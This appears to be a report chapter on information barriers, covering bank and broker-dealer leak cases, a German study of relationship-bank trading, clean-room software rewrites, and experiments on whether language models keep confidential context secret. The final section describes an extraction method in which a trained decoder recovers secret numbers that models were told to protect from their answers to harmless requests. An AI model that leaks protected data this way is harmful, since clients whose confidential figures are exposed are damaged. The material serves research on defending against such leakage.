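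Reviewers need to check options and other derivatives as well as Cedar's shares, because someone who knows about the bid could profit from any of them. They also need accurate dates. In its *Targeted Examination Letter on Information Barriers*, FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, asks a firm when it first spoke to a client about a deal, when the deal became public and when the security went on the watch or restricted list. With those dates, an examiner can see how long the firm knew about the deal before it started looking for leaks.

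Compliance staff can flag a suspicious trade and still miss the leak behind it. Barrack and colleagues describe a Wells Fargo broker who learned from a customer that a private equity firm planned to buy Burger King. He made $175,000 by trading on the news. Compliance staff noticed that he had traded within ten days of the announcement, among other warning signs, but closed the matter without investigating. Wells Fargo paid a $5 million penalty in 2014. No information barrier inside the firm would have stopped the broker from hearing the news, because it came from a customer, so the firm's only real protection was the compliance review.

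Goldman Sachs research analysts met traders at weekly "huddles" to discuss trading ideas. The SEC found hundreds of cases in which an analyst changed a stock's published rating within five business days of discussing the stock at a huddle. The firm's surveillance system did not flag suspicious trades that made less than $650,000. Goldman paid $22 million in 2012 to settle with the SEC and FINRA.

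### The SEC staff's 2012 review

In September 2012 the SEC published a staff report on how 19 broker-dealers protected confidential information (SEC, 2012). SEC examiners had visited six of the largest, and examiners from FINRA and the New York Stock Exchange covered the other 13. The examiners found that firms had fixed many of the problems from 1990. Training was more formal, records of wall crossings were better, and compliance staff had much more say over the watch list.

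Most of the weaknesses found were in areas the formal procedures didn't cover. Staff who held material non-public information had many informal, undocumented conversations with people who sold or traded securities. At some firms, senior executives could see confidential information from one unit while running another that might profit from it, with few if any restrictions. Some firms gave confidential information to sales, trading or research staff for business reasons and then had no process for reviewing the trades that followed.

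Pinedo's summary adds several practical failures:

- Bankers were sometimes slow to tell the control room about a deal, which delayed its entry on a monitoring list.
- No firm said it had a way to detect confidentiality agreements that staff had made by email or orally without telling the control room.
- Firms had no formal procedures for removing investors from an online data room when they dropped out of a deal, or for closing the room afterwards.

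The examiners also described practices they thought effective. Some firms designed separate reports for different kinds of confidential information, so that a loan and a takeover triggered different checks. Some extended their reviews to credit default swaps (contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults) and other derivatives. Firms often monitored which employees opened confidential electronic files, and checked that key cards and network permissions still matched people's jobs.

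These observations help in designing a barrier, but they don't show how often barriers fail. The examiners were assessing procedures, and unrecorded conversations are hard to count.

### Virtu's shared password

Virtu Americas, a broker-dealer, traded for its own profit and also carried out orders for large institutions. The institutions' trades were confidential because anyone who knew what a big investor was buying might guess what it would do next. The SEC alleged that, from at least January 2018 to April 2019, the firm lacked reasonable procedures to keep its own traders away from this information.

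Virtually all employees at Virtu could allegedly open a database of customers' names and the securities, prices and volumes of their completed trades, using a generic username and password that was widely known in the firm. According to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles SEC Charges Over Customer Information Access Failures*, the SEC claimed that the firm knew its traders had access and responded by allowing more people to log in at once. The firm also allegedly did not track who logged in or what they took. The SEC said Virtu was meanwhile telling customers that information barriers protected their data.

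The SEC sued Virtu Americas and its parent, Virtu Financial, in September 2023. It accused both firms of misleading customers and the public, and Virtu Americas of breaking Section 15(g). A judge refused to dismiss the case in August 2024. The National Law Review's *SEC Settles with Broker-Dealer for Policy and Procedure Violations* (2025) reports that lawyers for both sides agreed at the hearing that there were no earlier cases on point about Section 15(g).

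The two sides settled before trial. On 2 December 2025 the court ordered Virtu Americas to pay $2.5 million and permanently barred it from violating Section 15(g), according to the SEC's *Virtu Financial, Inc.; Virtu Americas LLC* (2025). The SEC agreed to dismiss its other claims against the firm and all its claims against the parent, and it can't bring them again. Virtu Americas neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

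Alston & Bird's *SEC Settles with Virtu over Customer MNPI Controls* (2025) concludes that poor controls can lead to enforcement even without evidence of misuse. If the allegations about the database are right, that evidence would have been hard to find. When traders share a login, an investigator can't use it to tell which of them looked at an order, nor can an innocent trader use it to prove that he didn't.

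### Do trading records show leaks?

Researchers can look for signs of leaks inside a bank by checking whether its traders seem to know more than they should. In the most detailed study, Haselmann and colleagues linked two sets of confidential German records from 2012 to 2017. These were the financial regulator BaFin's records of trades by every institution with a German banking licence and the central bank's register of large loans. They used about 168 million trades to examine how 47 banks traded the shares of 618 companies around 39,994 events, such as profit warnings and takeovers.

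They counted a bank as a company's relationship bank if it was the largest lender or provided at least a quarter of the company's loans. They then compared how relationship banks and other banks traded in the two weeks before each event. Their main model is, in simplified notation,

N = β₁R + β₂(R × P) + event effect + bank-and-industry effect + error

N is the number of shares a bank bought minus the number it sold, scaled by the company's total shares. R is 1 for a relationship bank and 0 for any other. P is 1 if the share price beat the market around the event and 0 if it did worse. So β₁ measures relationship banks' extra buying before bad news, and β₂ measures how much that extra buying changes before good news. The event effect removes anything that influenced all the banks alike. The bank-and-industry effect removes a bank's habits in an industry, including any general talent for trading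 that industry's shares.

The results were clearest for unscheduled events, which outsiders find hard to predict. Relationship banks' net purchases were larger by 0.002% of the company's shares before good news, and their net sales were larger by 0.0007% before bad news. These positions are small, since the extra purchase comes to about €44,000 in a company worth €2.2 billion, the sample average.

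Another measure of the advantage is how often a bank was on the right side both before and after an event. A bank that traded by flipping a coin would be right both times 25% of the time, and the banks as a whole managed 25.7%. For unscheduled events that moved the price by more than 2%, a lending relationship raised a bank's chance of doing so by 6.2 percentage points. Across all their trading, banks made roughly €400,000 more per quarter from each borrower's shares than from those of other companies.

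Haselmann and colleagues tested whether the banks' trading advantage could come simply from understanding their borrowers well. Expertise should outlast a loan, but the banks had no significant advantage before the lending relationship began or after it ended. The advantage was larger in the quarter after a bank made a new loan, when it would have just received fresh information. The researchers also looked at events, such as mergers and lawsuits, that involved a borrower and a second company with which the bank had no lending relationship. Relationship banks were about 20 percentage points more likely to trade the second company's shares in the right direction around these events, but they had no such advantage at that company's other events.

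These tests make expertise an unlikely explanation, but they don't show how the information reached the traders. Banks were more likely to close a losing bet on a borrower before unscheduled news. That pattern would fit a warning from risk managers, but a tip from a loan officer could also produce it.

The evidence that some traders knew they were doing wrong is more indirect. Relationship banks built their profitable positions through many small trades, and the effect disappeared for events that moved the price by more than 10%. Almost all the insider-trading prosecutions that BaFin disclosed in those years involved price moves larger than that. Traders also split orders for innocent reasons, such as to avoid moving the price. But the same bank changed how it traded the same share when a lending relationship began or ended, which is harder to explain innocently.

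Separating the departments more firmly may not help much. A 2013 German law required banks with very large trading businesses to move their own-account trading into a separate subsidiary by July 2016. Haselmann and colleagues found similar signs of informed trading before and after the reform. But the law had many exceptions and left risk management centralised.

### Why other studies found less

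By contrast, Griffin, Shu and Topaloglu (2012), in *Examining the Dark Side of Financial Markets*, found little evidence that investment banks' clients profited from what the banks knew through takeover advice, share issues and loans. They tested this using trading data from individual brokers. Massa and Rehman (2008), whose work Haselmann and colleagues cite, had found that mutual funds traded profitably in the shares of companies that borrowed from the funds' affiliated banks.

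The studies may disagree partly because they used different data. Griffin and colleagues argued that their records of individual trades cast doubt on earlier studies, which typically used holdings that investors reported once a quarter. Quarterly holdings can't show whether a fund bought the day before an announcement or the day after. But the difference in data can't be the whole explanation, because the German study also used individual trades and did find leaks.

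The studies also looked at different traders. A bank that tips off a client has to trust the client to keep quiet, while a bank trading for itself can keep the information in-house and take the profit. The events differed too. Griffin and colleagues found little connected trading before takeovers or earnings announcements, and many investors prepare for earnings announcements because they are scheduled. The German effects were strongest when the news was unscheduled. But the German study also found informed trading before takeovers, so the choice of events can't fully explain the difference in results. German companies traditionally have close ties to a main lender, which may give their banks more confidential information to leak.

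The German results mostly describe a few large banks, since the top five accounted for 83% of the lending relationships. Leaving out any single bank did not change the findings, however. The results are also averages, and a pattern across thousands of events can show that information is probably crossing the wall but can't prove that a particular trade was illegal or identify who talked. Trading records also wouldn't reveal a trader who heard bad news about Cedar and dropped a plan to buy its shares.

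## Clean-room reverse engineering

A software company that wants to replace a rival's product has a more delicate job than a law firm or a bank, because its programmers need to know what the product does without learning how the rival wrote it. A clean room is a procedure in which people who have never seen a protected work build a substitute from a checked description of what it does. *Implementing a Software Clean Room*, a chapter of *The Software IP Detective's Handbook*, traces the name to chip factories, which filter out particles that could ruin silicon wafers.

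### The procedure and its records

The company divides the work between analysts, who study the original, and programmers, who write the replacement. Lawyers sometimes call these groups the dirty team and the clean team. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* (2002) describes the basic procedure, and LinuxInsider adds the check on questions. The law firm Reed Smith advises companies to keep records as they go, since these are the evidence that the new program is independent. Each step calls for a different record:

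1. The analysts work out how the original behaves. They can test it, read its manuals, convert its machine code back into readable source code, or read the source code itself if it is available. The company keeps proof of purchase, to show that it obtained the product lawfully.
2. The analysts write a specification of what the program does, without including any of its code. They date their drafts and note where each requirement came from, so that they can later explain why it is there.
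3. A reviewer, generally an intellectual property lawyer, strikes out anything that copyright might protect. The company keeps the approved version, because it may have to show exactly what the programmers received.
4. The programmers write new code from the specification. They have never seen the original source code, and ideally have never seen any part of the product. The company records their work histories and saves their drafts, which show how they arrived at their own solutions.
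5. If the programmers have questions, they send them to the reviewer, who checks them before the analysts answer. The company keeps the questions and the answers, since an unrecorded conversation could have carried anything.

In a clean room, the reviewer restricts what information reaches the programmers, who can then use it however they like. A bank that brings an analyst over its wall, by contrast, gives her the information and then restricts what she can do.

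### Cloning the IBM PC

The best-known clean rooms reproduced the BIOS of the IBM personal computer, the built-in software that starts the machine and lets programs use its screen, keyboard and disks. Other manufacturers wanted to sell computers that ran the same programs, so they needed a BIOS that responded to those programs as IBM's did.

IBM had printed the source code of its BIOS in a technical manual, so the code was not secret, but copyright still prohibited competitors from copying it. Publication also made it harder to find programmers who had not seen the code, because anyone who worked with IBM's machines might have read the manual.

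In *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*, Willison (2026) dates Compaq's clone of IBM's BIOS to 1982. One team of Compaq engineers reverse engineered the BIOS to write a specification, and another team built a new BIOS from it. Phoenix Technologies also used two teams. According to GoDaddy, a web-hosting company, Phoenix's analysts described the BIOS as thoroughly as they could without referring to its code. Programmers with no prior knowledge of IBM's code then worked only from that description.

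Suppose a program uses the BIOS to display a letter on the screen. The specification must include the number the program uses to call this service, where the program puts the letter, and what happens when the cursor reaches the end of a line. If any of these differ from IBM's version, existing programs may fail. The specification should leave out IBM's instructions for displaying the letter and the programmers' comments on them.

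Phoenix's programmers might still have written a few lines that looked like IBM's, because there are few sensible ways to display a letter. Phoenix could use records of what the programmers had seen to argue that they had not copied those lines.

### Why it helps to prove that nobody looked

In the United States, a copyright owner suing for infringement has to prove that the defendant copied the work. Direct evidence is rare, so owners usually try to show that the defendant had access to the original and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected parts. Access means an opportunity to see or copy the work. If two programmers independently write the same routine, neither has infringed the other's copyright. A company that can prove its programmers had no access therefore has a good defense even if the programs look alike.

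Digital Law Online warns that a programmer who has read the original source code might copy it unconsciously. It cites a case in which a court held that George Harrison infringed the copyright in "He's So Fine", a song he had heard years earlier, when he wrote "My Sweet Lord". Even honest programmers therefore need to be kept from reading the code to rule out unconscious copying.

The specification can cross the barrier because copyright protects the way a programmer expresses an idea and leaves the idea free for others to use. The U.S. Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation" from protection. Under the merger doctrine, others can also copy the expression if there is essentially only one way to express the idea.

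In *Bolkiah* the burden of proof was on KPMG, whereas here the copyright owner has to show that copying actually took place.

### NEC v. Intel

In the 1980s Intel accused the Japanese company NEC of copying the microcode in Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors. Microcode consists of instructions stored inside a chip that control which transistors switch to carry out each command. NEC's competing chips had to respond to the same commands as Intel's, so some similarity was likely even without copying.

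NEC used a clean room to produce evidence. An engineer received the appropriate hardware, but not NEC's or Intel's microcode, and wrote his own. Tech Monitor reported at the end of the trial that NEC considered the result very similar to Intel's microcode, while Intel saw significant differences.

A company normally hopes its clean-room code will look different from the original, but NEC wanted this version to resemble Intel's. The engineer could not have copied microcode he had never seen, so any features his version shared with Intel's probably came from the hardware and the task. The experiment resembles the non-interference test of changing 40 to 50. It could not prove that NEC's own designers had not copied Intel's microcode, but it could make the similarities between the two companies' microcode much weaker evidence of copying.

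Judge Gray ruled in *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp.* (1989) that copyright could protect microcode, but he found that Intel had not proved infringement. He also ruled that the alleged infringer bears the burden of showing that an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. NEC's experiment could help show this. Smarter MSP, a blog for technology service companies, reports that the court called clean-room development "persuasive evidence" of non-infringement.

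Gray also ruled that Intel had forfeited its copyright because some of its licensees had sold chips without copyright notices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intel Loses NEC Trial but Claims Anti-Piracy Victory*. NEC would therefore have won even if its clean-room experiment had not persuaded him.

### Altai writes the same program twice

Altai, a Texas software company, wrote one component of its software twice, first with a programmer who had code from a rival, Computer Associates, and then without him. Computer Associates sold a program that scheduled jobs on IBM mainframes. Its ADAPTER component translated the program's requests into a form the customer's operating system could handle.

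Altai sold a competing scheduler called ZEKE. In January 1984 Claude Arney, who had worked on ADAPTER, left Computer Associates to help Altai make ZEKE run on another operating system. He took ADAPTER's source code with him, breaking agreements he had signed. He persuaded James Williams, until then Altai's only programmer, to put all of ZEKE's requests to the operating system into a separate component, without telling him where the idea came from. Arney copied about 30% of this component, OSCAR 3.4, from ADAPTER. Judge Pratt found in *Computer Associates International Inc. v. Altai Inc* (1991) that nobody else at Altai knew Arney had the code.

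Computer Associates sued in August 1988. Williams had Arney identify the copied sections but did not look at the ADAPTER code himself. After consulting a lawyer, he locked the code away and excluded Arney from the rewrite. He gave the work to eight programmers who had not helped develop OSCAR, and barred them from seeing OSCAR 3.4 or talking to Arney. Williams gave them brief descriptions of the services ZEKE needed from the operating system, based on a version of ZEKE that Altai had sold before OSCAR existed. The rewrite, OSCAR 3.5, took about six work-months.

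Digital Law Online calls this a "limited clean room". Its weakness was that Williams wrote the specification after discussing the copying with Arney. Computer Associates argued that he had indirect access to ADAPTER through these conversations, particularly when he drew up the parameter lists, which set out the information that one part of a program passes to another.

Pratt avoided this question by assuming that Altai had access. He found that its employees had not taken advantage of that access and had made a good-faith effort to remove the copied material. He then compared the two programs with the help of Randall Davis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, whom he had appointed as the court's expert. Davis gave the code a weight of 1,000, the parameter lists and macros (single instructions that start a series of operations) 100 each, the list of services 1, and the overall organisation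 0.

Virtually no lines of code in OSCAR 3.5 were identical to ADAPTER's. Davis could not determine whether Altai had copied the parameter lists and macros to any significant extent. Computer Associates had the burden of proof, so Pratt resolved this doubt against it and ruled that OSCAR 3.5 did not infringe. Despite the rewrite, Altai still owed $364,444 for past infringement in OSCAR 3.4.

The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, agreed about OSCAR 3.5. Judge Walker's opinion in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1992) set out a three-step test for comparing the structure of programs. A court first breaks the original program into levels, from individual instructions up to its overall purpose. At each level it removes ideas, anything dictated by efficiency or outside requirements, and anything in the public domain. It then checks whether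 the defendant copied any of what remains and how important that part is. A clean-room reviewer has to do much of this filtering in advance.

### What the rewrite could not cure

Computer Associates also accused Altai of misusing its trade secrets. Copyright protects the expression of an idea, while trade-secret law protects the content in any form, so a programmer can replace every line of code and still use the secret.

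Pratt dismissed this claim because he thought federal copyright law overrode it. The appeals court initially agreed, but after a rehearing it held that a trade-secret claim can rest on a breach of confidence, which is not part of a copyright claim. Although OSCAR 3.5 contained no protected expression, Walker wrote that it might still have "embodied many of CA's trade secrets". Altai had also written that version after learning from the lawsuit what Arney had done, so it could no longer plead ignorance.

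Altai had a better excuse for OSCAR 3.4, but the court thought Williams might have had reason to be suspicious. Williams had once worked for Computer Associates, and his office was next to Arney's. The Second Circuit's amended opinion (1992) quotes his testimony that Arney came in "a number of times daily, asking questions".

No court decided whether Altai had misused trade secrets. The trial court ruled that Computer Associates had missed Texas's two-year deadline for suing. The Texas Supreme Court refused to apply an exception for claims that the owner discovers late, and the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Computer Associates International, Inc. v. Altai, Inc.* (1995). A trade secret owner can now sue under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act, and the law firm Finnegan argues that copyright law should not override such a claim.

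A company that buys a product and takes it apart is in a much stronger position than Altai, because federal trade-secret law does not treat reverse engineering as improper. Compaq's analysts studied a computer that anyone could buy, whereas Arney's source code came from a breach of duty. Putting a second team between the stolen code and the finished product does not change how the company got the secret.

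The same problem would arise with Alder's limit of 40 million. If an analyst read Alder's board minute and told Birch's advisers in her own words that the other bidder would stop at 40 million, she would disclose the secret without copying any of the minute's wording. A reviewer trained to look for copyrighted expression would have no reason to stop her. To protect Alder, the reviewer would have to remove the fact itself.

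### How clean rooms leak

The specification can include protected expression, which a reviewer has to separate from ideas. Judge Learned Hand wrote in 1930 that "nobody has ever been able to fix that boundary, and nobody ever can", and courts have drawn it in very different places. In the 1986 case *Whelan*, a court treated the program's overall purpose as its idea and everything not necessary to that purpose as expression. A cautious reviewer applying *Whelan* would have to remove most descriptions of a program's structure. Under *Altai*, the reviewer could keep any structure that efficiency or compatibility required.

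Cutting too much from the specification can also force the programmers to guess or ask questions, for example about how the BIOS handles the end of a line. Each answer is another way for information to cross the barrier. Suppose a programmer asks why a test is failing and an analyst replies, "Sort the list first." The reply contains no code, but it may reveal how the original works. A reviewer can catch such answers, but the review delays the project.

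A builder may also be contaminated without the company knowing. Asking Arney whether he was clean would not have helped Altai, since he was hiding the source code from the company. An honest programmer might have forgotten reading IBM's manual years earlier. A company can check work histories and restrict access to files, but it still depends on people to report what they have seen.

Records kept to prove the programmers' independence also preserve evidence of mistakes. If an analyst sends the programmers a protected passage, the other side can use the log against them.

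### Doing without one

A clean room is one way to prove independence, but the law does not require it. Altai won its copyright dispute over OSCAR 3.5 even though the judge assumed it had access to the original. Willison reports that Dan Blanchard called clean-room methodology "a means to an end, not the end itself" in the dispute over chardet, software he had maintained for years and then rewrote with an AI agent.

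Without a clean room, the company must rely much more on comparing the finished programs. Digital Law Online argues that this is risky for someone who replaces an existing program piece by piece, because each intermediate version may infringe and the final one may keep the original's structure. It suggests that only something as drastic as a clean room would break the link between the original program and its replacement, but acknowledges that no court had decided the point.

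Even a perfect clean room is no defence against a patent claim, because a company can infringe a patent without copying anything. Clean rooms are also expensive. Reed Smith notes that a rigorous one needs two teams, legal supervision and months or years of engineering, so companies that wanted to use someone else's code usually found it cheaper to accept the licence terms.

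## Telling a model to disregard what is in its context

A clean room works because its programmers have never seen the original. In the weakest barrier for an AI system, the firm instead leaves Alder's papers in the agent's context and adds an instruction such as "Do not use or reveal anything in the Alder file." This takes almost no work to set up, since it needs no second team or separate files. Courts have long given jurors much the same instruction, so there is good evidence on how well people follow it.

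### Jurors and judges

Jurors sometimes hear evidence that the law excludes, for example because a witness blurts it out, and the judge then tells them to disregard it. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants. The excluded evidence reliably moved verdicts in the direction it pointed, and the instruction did not eliminate the effect. According to *Can Jurors Ignore Inadmissible Evidence?*, some jurors can also try so hard to ignore prejudicial evidence that they end up favouring the defendant.

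Jurors may be able to disregard inadmissible evidence but choose not to. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), in *Intentionally Biased*, argue that people often deliberately use information they were told to ignore. That would fit another of Steblay's findings, that jurors may comply better when the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible, since an explanation can help only if jurors are able to disregard the evidence.

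Judges have more training than jurors and more respect for the rules. In *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005), Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski gave judges one of two versions of the same case, which differed only in whether it included inadmissible information. In one case, judges set pain and suffering damages for a teacher who had lost his right arm in a truck accident. Some judges also learned how much the teacher had demanded in failed settlement talks, with a reminder that those talks were inadmissible. Judges who saw a demand for $175,000 awarded $612,000 on average, while those who saw no figure awarded $1,396,000. When the demand was $10 million, judges who saw it awarded $2,210,000 on average, while those who saw no figure awarded $808,000. The medians differed less. They were $500,000 with the low demand and $600,000 without it, and $1 million with the high demand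 and $700,000 without it.

Another case concerned whether a film studio had promised a consultant a producer credit. Some judges first had to rule on a tape in which the consultant admitted to his lawyer that he had never asked for one. Of the judges who ruled the tape privileged, and so had to ignore it, 29.2% found for the consultant, compared with 55.6% of judges who never encountered the tape. Some judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case.

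The judges did ignore a confession that police had obtained after the defendant asked for a lawyer. When deciding whether police had probable cause for a search, they also ignored what the search had turned up. But Wistrich and colleagues doubt that judges can tell in advance which information they will manage to ignore.

Alder's limit resembles the settlement demand more than the confession, because it is a number the adviser learned in private and is directly relevant to the number the adviser has to produce.

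### A secret word and a short story

Holtzman and West, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether language models can keep a word out of their writing. They gave a model one of 15 secret words, such as "violin", "patience" or "invoice", and told it not to mention, refer to or hint at the word. They then asked it for a short story on any subject. The same model later read two stories written with different secrets and had to pick the one that went with a given word. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever story came first.

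No story contained its secret word, but readers often matched the word to its story. The first two columns below give the percentage of correct matches in about 420 trials per model. The last column shows how often a reader named the exact word within 20 guesses after seeing one story, when the writer had instructions not to reveal it.

| Model | Order not to reveal the word | Order to hide it actively | Exact word named, out of 30 |
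|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3 | 26.7 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1 | 25.0 | 14 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6 | 47.5 | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5 | 26.0 | 8 |
| Grok 4 | 63.9 | 30.3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6 | 21.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 8.8 | 1 |

The secret word usually leaked through the story's subject. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase every evening to polish a great lens.

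When the models were given the word without being asked to keep it secret, readers matched the stories of four of the five main models almost perfectly. Telling the models not to reveal the word lowered the score by 20 to 27 percentage points for Llama, DeepSeek and Sonnet, but Opus stayed at 78%. All five models leaked more when the secret was in the user's message instead of the standing instructions, with DeepSeek reaching 94%. A client's confidential figures would often arrive that way, in a message or an attached document.

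### Why hiding the word made matters worse

The second column shows the results when the researchers told the models to avoid any theme, image or word that a reader might associate with the secret. Every model except DeepSeek fell well below 50%, which is not a success, though it can look like one.

When Opus was given this order and the secret was "patience", it wrote about a man who hurls a plate at the wall, grabs his keys and drives off at over ninety. The reader compares this story with one that had a different secret and contains an ordinary amount of patience. Asked which story goes with "patience", the reader picks the calmer one and is wrong. When the reader is wrong 75% of the time, anyone who knows that the model steers away from its secret can reverse the reader's answers and be right 75% of the time. For GPT-5.4, reversing the answers would give 91.2% accuracy.

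Under the same order, Sonnet set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the secret. But when the secret was "lighthouse", it set the story in a hospital waiting room. A reader of several of Sonnet's stories could have spotted the secret from the missing lighthouse.

The stronger order did protect against readers who had to name the word outright. They succeeded in only 2 of 210 attempts, compared with 45 when the order was merely not to reveal the word. It's much easier to tell that a writer is avoiding "patience" when someone has suggested the word first. A rival bidder often has that advantage. Birch, for example, could list a few plausible limits for Alder and ask which one best explains the advice.

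Holtzman and West suspect that this happens because a model has to attend to a word in order to avoid it, and the word can then influence the many small choices of setting, character and image in a story. Their decoy experiment supports this. They told models to focus on a second word instead, and in Llama's case the real secret became undetectable (51%), while readers could match the decoy 71% of the time. A decoy would be little use in the Birch job, because an agent that concentrated on a false limit of 55 million might protect Alder's secret but could give Birch terrible advice.

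Leakage rose with model size. Llama models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters showed none, while one with 70 billion reached 84%. In Google's Gemma family, the 4-billion model showed 59% leakage, and the two larger ones reached 83 to 84%. Larger models are probably better at keeping track of their instructions over a long text, and they also write more varied stories. This pattern gives little reason to expect the more capable models released since these tests to leak less.

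Short jokes leaked nothing, because the models produced the same jokes whatever the secret word was. For 11 of the 15 words, Opus produced the joke that scientists don't trust atoms because they make up everything. When asked for jokes with a long, elaborate setup, Sonnet and DeepSeek leaked about as much as they had in stories. Only Llama clearly leaked the word in five-paragraph essays, which have a rigid structure.

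Single words and fiction are very different from a bid file. With more ordinary words from a list of common nouns, the four leakiest of the main models scored only 60 to 70%. Thousands of other words would also influence the output alongside a board minute, and they might mask its effect.

### Recovering a number from ordinary answers

Alder's secret is a number, the kind of secret that Fairoze and colleagues studied first. They put a random number into a model's context with an instruction never to reveal it. When asked directly, all eight commercial models they tested refused to disclose it in all 160 attempts. The researchers then made harmless requests, such as for a list of four-digit numbers, and collected the answers for 1,000 different secrets. They trained a small language model, the decoder, to predict the secret from the answers, and tested it on secrets it had not seen.

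The decoder recovered every two-digit secret from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit secrets, it got all four digits right 82% of the time with Opus and 44% with Gemini, where a blind guess would succeed once in 10,000. The Opus figure depended on choosing each request based on the digits already recovered; with fixed requests, it was also 44%. For eight-digit secrets, the decoder got 41% of Gemini's digits right, against 10% by chance. These are the best results for each model across many kinds of request and several decoders, so they show what a determined attacker might achieve rather than how much leaks in a typical conversation.

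With Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, the decoder never did better than chance at four digits or more, although both models leaked at one and two digits.

A second experiment used personal facts of the kind an assistant keeps in memory, taken from a benchmark called CIMemories. The researchers put a random selection of a user's facts into the context of Opus 4.6, gave it routine tasks, and asked the decoder whether a particular fact had been there. They scored it by

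advantage = true positive rate − false positive rate

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The decoder scored 0.319. A language model that simply read the answers and looked for the facts scored 0.058. Much of this difference comes from the decoder's readiness to say yes. It detected 63.8% of the facts that were present, but must also have reported about 32% of those that were absent. When the researchers made it as cautious as the text-reading judge, it detected 14.0% against the judge's 8.2%. This is still 1.7 times as many, and some were facts that the answers never mentioned. The test covered only one user's profile.

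### How avoiding a number gives it away

Fairoze and colleagues propose that models leak a number by avoiding it. They measure this avoidance as

suppression = 1 − P(secret) / 10⁻ᴺ

where N is the number of digits and P(secret) is how often the secret appears among the N-digit numbers the model writes. Suppose the secret is 40. A model that picked two-digit numbers evenly would write 40 about once in every 100. If it writes 40 once in every 200, suppression is 0.5, and if it never does, suppression is 1. Anyone who collects a few thousand of its numbers and finds no 40 among them has a good idea of the secret.

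Several results support this account. The decoder could recover the protected number, but not another number of the same length in the context that the model had not been told to protect. Models that suppressed more also leaked more, with a rank correlation of 0.95 across the eight. This is weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because the correlation mainly separates the models that leak from those that don't. Opus suppressed less than GPT-5.4 (0.63 against 0.69) but leaked more.

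The decoder got about 5% of Opus's digits right, no better than chance, when the instruction was a terse one-line request for confidentiality, and 64% right when it was a long, emphatic policy. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, while Gemini suppressed its secrets almost completely under every wording and leaked under all of them. A firm that responded to a leak by writing a sterner instruction could therefore make the confidential figure easier to recover. But a casual instruction would presumably do less to stop the agent from stating the figure outright.

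Suppression could also hurt Birch. If recent sales of similar companies supported a bid of 40 million, an agent trying to keep that number out of its answer might recommend 39 or 42 instead. Like the jurors who lean towards the defendant, the agent would have changed its decision because it was trying to ignore the forbidden fact.

### Who could read the leak, and who is harmed anyway

The decoder depends on conditions that a rival bidder would often lack. Someone has to train it on the target model's answers, although decoders trained on other models partly worked. Whoever uses it must know how many digits the secret has. The firm must also have told the model to protect a particular value, because a general request to be discreet gives the model nothing specific to avoid. Requests for numbers of the same length as the secret leaked the most, and open-ended requests leaked almost nothing.

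That last result seems to contradict the result from the stories, which were very open-ended, but the secrets were of different kinds. "Lighthouse" can supply a setting and a plot, while 4,817 suggests no theme and affects the output mainly when the model has to produce numbers. A secret probably leaks most through tasks that call for similar content.

Birch normally receives one report and cannot ask for thousands of random numbers from a session that holds Alder's file. Recovery is a greater danger for an assistant that holds its owner's private data while answering many messages from outsiders. But Alder can lose even if Birch recovers nothing, as it did when the agent recommended 41 million. These experiments measure disclosure by detecting changes that the secret made to the output, and any such change is a failure of non-interference.

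### Deciding as if the fact were unknown

The ideal test would have a model make a decision, rather than write a story or list numbers. It would give the model a legal case or a proposed trade with one forbidden fact, and compare its decisions with those it makes without the fact. Tests of exactly this kind are hard to find, but several are similar.

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, they also showed the models a grade supposedly from an earlier round, which they had drawn at random from values below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades as a result. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.71 points on average, and the share of its grades that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points. Giving some weight to an earlier grade is not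 unreasonable, since the models had no evidence that it was random. But a warning to disregard the grade did not reduce the effect in the one combination of model and task on which the researchers tried it. In a separate experiment on a company's classification data, the warning did improve accuracy.

In the cases the researchers examined most closely, the models reacted mostly to the presence of an earlier grade, and its exact value made comparatively little difference. An agent that reacted this way could give the same advice whether the figure was 40 or 50, so the firm would also need a run without any figure.

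*LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) describes a similar failure. Models' reports of how aversive a task was changed with the wording of a tool's description. Four models then received an instruction to treat that wording as cosmetic and report only on the task's outcome. Two, Gemini and Grok, still showed the effect. Claude Opus stopped using the tool, much like the judges who said they would withdraw.

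Models can sometimes resist misleading information in their context. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites work in which models grading answers often ignored a wrong reference answer, and concludes that how much a misleading signal influences a model depends on the task and the signal's form.

The closest thing to a trading test concerns forecasts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to estimate the probability of events, such as election results, using only what people knew before January 2023. For some questions the outcome was already in the models' training data, and for others it came too late to be. They scored each forecast by

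B = (p − y)²

where p is the probability the model gave and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A model that truly put its knowledge aside should do equally well on both sets of questions. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between them.

The later questions might have been harder, so the researchers compared two models on the same questions, about events in late 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, scored 0.136. GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, scored 0.204, though the two did about equally well on events that neither could have known. The knowledge here was in the weights, and a model may treat a fact in its context differently. Still, the task is very close to the one the firm would set its agent.

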